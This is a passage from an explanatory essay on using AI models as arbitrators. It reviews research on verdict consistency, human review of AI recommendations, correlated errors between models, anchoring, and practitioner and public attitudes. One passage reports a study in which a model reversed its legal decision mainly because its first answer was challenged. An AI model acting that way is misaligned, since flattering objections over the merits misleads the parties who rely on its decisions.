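The quality of the arguments had a larger effect. When large commercial models were the judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 66 to 79 percent of the time. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half of its cases if advocates made no difference. Legal systems accept that better lawyers win more often, and judges should consider arguments. But judges had disagreed on these cases, so the experiment cannot show whether better arguments led to better decisions. It does suggest that Ana should not rely on an AI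 arbitrator to make up for a badly written submission.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, on applying written rules to customer service conversations. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When given the same request again, five of the six models scored at least 0.85 for agreement with their own verdicts. Models from different companies agreed less with one another, at 0.71 for rules written in English and 0.55 for rules in Korean. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64.

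The models disagreed partly because some read more literally than others. In 36 cases, a customer qualified for an exception but mentioned the reason only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 percent of the verdicts followed the literal wording. Suppose Marta had sent an email within the thirty days that described the extra work and said she hoped the contractor would "sort it out". A literal model might find that she never asked for payment, while another might accept the email as a request. Choosing the model would be much like choosing an arbitrator with known views. A company that writes the standard contract could test several models on typical disputes and name the one that suits it.

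*JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI evaluators on 880 grading items and found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all four types of task. The drop was large enough to matter in practice on two of them, and by far the largest on the task with answers on a scale. The tasks were not legal, but if the same pattern holds in arbitration, a model may be more consistent about who should win than about how much the winner should get.

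Human decisions vary too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even though the courts assigned cases at random. It also lists evidence that a number mentioned earlier can pull a judge's own figure towards it. The same could easily happen to an arbitrator who reads "€20,000" in a draft before working out the damages.

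### Law students who checked an AI's recommendations

The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor asks to win because the debtor never responded. Its staff spend about four minutes reviewing each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 188 requests the court had granted and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10 percent should have led to a smaller one.

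Researchers worked with a court's judges and lawyers to build an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each case file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends an answer and links to the supporting passages. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 percent less time. They made 62 percent fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 47 percent fewer on whether the creditor had sued in time.

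Students using the assistant rejected most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that students without it would have caught. On average across the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88 percent of the time, the assistant alone 93 percent, and students with the assistant 94 percent. Human review therefore added only about one point to the assistant's accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. For the gain to be so small, the students must also have overruled many correct recommendations.

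If the American Arbitration Association published how often its arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome, a high rate would show that they were making their own decisions, but not that the decisions had improved. To find that out, the association would need independent experts to decide a sample of the cases without seeing the AI's draft or the arbitrator's award.

The study's design may explain some of the students' gain. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which probably hurt the group without the assistant more because it was slower. The students were also new to debt cases and had more than twice as long as the court's staff. But the researchers also sampled 92 requests before knowing their outcomes, and the court had approved all of them, including six with serious defects, so the assistant might help busy staff more than it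 helped careful students.

The task was also much simpler than deciding an arbitration. The students checked whether documents contained a date, an address or a matching sum. An arbitrator must weigh two sides' accounts, and a wrong analysis of a contract can look as convincing as a right one. The requirement that needed the most reasoning was tracing who had owned the debt. Six cases had defects in that requirement, and the students found half of them with or without the assistant.

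Worledge and colleagues linked every recommendation to its source because earlier research had found that people trust wrong answers more when AI adds a fluent explanation. Explanations that let people check the evidence can reduce this effect. Their trial did not compare versions with and without the links, so it did not measure how much the links helped. They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30 percent without any measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The association's system relies heavily on summaries, so this result is a reason for caution about it.

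An arbitrator who has decided hundreds of building disputes might catch more errors than a student, but he might also be more confident in overruling a correct draft. He would have less reason to be careful if he were paid a fixed fee and nobody could sue him. A useful trial would give experienced arbitrators draft awards, some containing an error such as Marta's miscounted deadline, and ask half of the arbitrators to write down a provisional view before reading the draft.

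### Whether a second AI makes a good appeal body

Where human review is expensive and only slightly improves on the AI, a second AI model could check the first instead, but its value depends on how often both models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

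These models are now old. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same. A losing party like Ana needs to know how often the second model is wrong in the cases where the first one was. Kim and colleagues instead measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. If the only issue is whether Ana must pay, there is one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

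*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in predicting the answers to 568 questions about future events. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. But any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a surprising event, so much of this overlap may reflect hard questions instead of similar models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement between models can change drastically depending on how much agreement researchers expect.

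Hard questions are a problem for appeals whatever causes the overlap, and a human reviewer can share a model's mistakes too. In the car accident experiment, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick tended to avoid the damages cap, as many of the judges did, so a human hearing an appeal against those models could have repeated their decision for the same reason. Only GPT-4.1 always chose the friends' home state, and GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would have corrected that. A second model is therefore useful for correcting faults specific to the first, but much less useful when the file or the question makes a mistake likely.

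Whether an AI reviewer sees the earlier verdict can also affect an appeal. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI evaluators corrected about 22 percent of a set of errors without seeing the earlier verdict, but only 11 percent when they saw it. In another set, their accuracy fell from 76 to 68 percent when they saw an earlier verdict that was wrong. The version with the verdict also changed other background details, so the verdict may not explain the whole drop. Asking the evaluators to reason step by step raised the correction rate to 37 percent without the verdict and 23 percent with it.

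*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) similarly reports that a false statement that an earlier check had assessed the work could change an AI evaluator's verdict, even when the evaluator could inspect the evidence itself. Neither study used legal cases, but both suggest that a second AI should decide from the original file without seeing the first award. Human appeal panels, by contrast, normally start from the award and look for errors in it.

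Asking the same AI to reconsider is riskier still. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case on the facts alone, then showed them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 55 to 66 percent of the time when the conversation included its first answer, but took the other side only 11 to 18 percent of the time when given the same facts and argument in a new conversation. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, switching in 6 to 11 percent of the conversations that included its first answer and taking the other side in 17 to 19 percent of the new ones. If an arbitration service let losing parties ask the system to reconsider, a model like Claude might reverse its decision mainly because someone had objected, while GPT-5.1 might keep its decision mainly because it had already made it.

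A second model could still help an institution decide which cases a person should examine. Suppose two models decide 100 disputes and each is wrong in 10, including 6 that both get wrong. They disagree in 8. A human who decides those 8 correctly will fix 4 of the first model's mistakes and will never see the other 6. Reviewing only the disagreements would be much cheaper than having a person rehear every case, but Ana would still need a way to reach a human when the models agree.

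### What arbitration practitioners say they will accept

Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) is the largest the university has conducted, with 2,402 responses to its questionnaire. It asked which tasks arbitrators could appropriately give to AI, on the assumption that they would supervise the process and review the output. The law firm White & Case (2025), which partnered with the university, published the results:

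| Task | Share who found it appropriate |
|---|---|
| Calculate damages, costs and interest | 77% |
| Summarise submissions or evidence | 66% |
| Draft the procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% |
| Assess the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% |
| Draft the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% |

A large majority therefore opposed the kind of process that the American Arbitration Association opened months later, even with a human reviewing the result. At least 80 percent of both arbitrators and counsel objected to AI drafting the reasoning. Their approval of AI for calculating damages deserves some suspicion, because they saw the task as arithmetic, while every damages expert the researchers interviewed had serious reservations about relying on a tool without knowing its method and assumptions. In Marta's case, calculating damages would mean deciding which hours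 counted as extra work and what rate to apply, and those choices could matter as much as who wins.

In the previous five years, 71 percent of respondents had never used AI to evaluate legal arguments, but 69 percent expected to do so at least sometimes in the next five. About half thought that arbitrators would rely on AI more and that arbitration would become faster, but only a quarter expected it to become cheaper. Asked what deterred people from using AI, 51 percent chose undetected errors and bias, and 28 percent chose the risk that a party would challenge an award because the arbitrator had used AI.

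These views come mainly from people who earn their living from arbitration. *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), a post on a private international law blog, reports that 35 percent of respondents were counsel, 17 percent were arbitrators and 14 percent were both. Only 3 percent were in-house lawyers, who are closest to the companies that pay for arbitration. Practitioners know better than most what can go wrong, but they also stand to lose work to automation. A company that wants a quick decision on a $90,000 invoice might accept more automation than its lawyers would.

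The survey closed in March 2025, before many practitioners could have tried the systems now on sale. There is little newer evidence. *Possibility for AI Arbitrators to Replace Human Arbitrators* (Al Fatayri, 2026) reports that practitioners still thought AI was better suited to complementing human decisions than to replacing them. In July 2026 the International Chamber of Commerce began a survey of how people use AI in arbitration, according to the law firm CMS.

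### Whether the public finds an AI decision fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. Some AI proceedings with these features scored about as well as human proceedings without them. The preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine cannot understand a litigant.

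If that explanation is right, people may become more willing to accept AI judges as the systems improve, provided that someone publishes believable evidence of their accuracy. The explanation also suggests that documents-only arbitration lacks one of the features that made AI decisions seem fairer. The association's system lets parties correct a summary of their case, which may provide some of the benefit of a hearing, but the experiment did not test that or measure how much a right of appeal to a human would add.

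Trust in AI judges also depends on the type of dispute. In two experiments with 1,822 participants, Yalcin and colleagues found that people trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one, although they expected an algorithm to be faster and cheaper. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. People would probably object less to an algorithm deciding a dispute over an invoice than a claim by a dismissed employee.

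The participants in these experiments read about disputes in which they had nothing at stake. Someone who rates an imaginary AI decision as fair may feel differently after losing €20,000. Real choices are better evidence. The association's system produced no award in its first four months, when both sides had to agree to use it, but even that is ambiguous, because a contractor who owes Marta money and expects to lose has a good reason to refuse any quick procedure, whoever decides the case.
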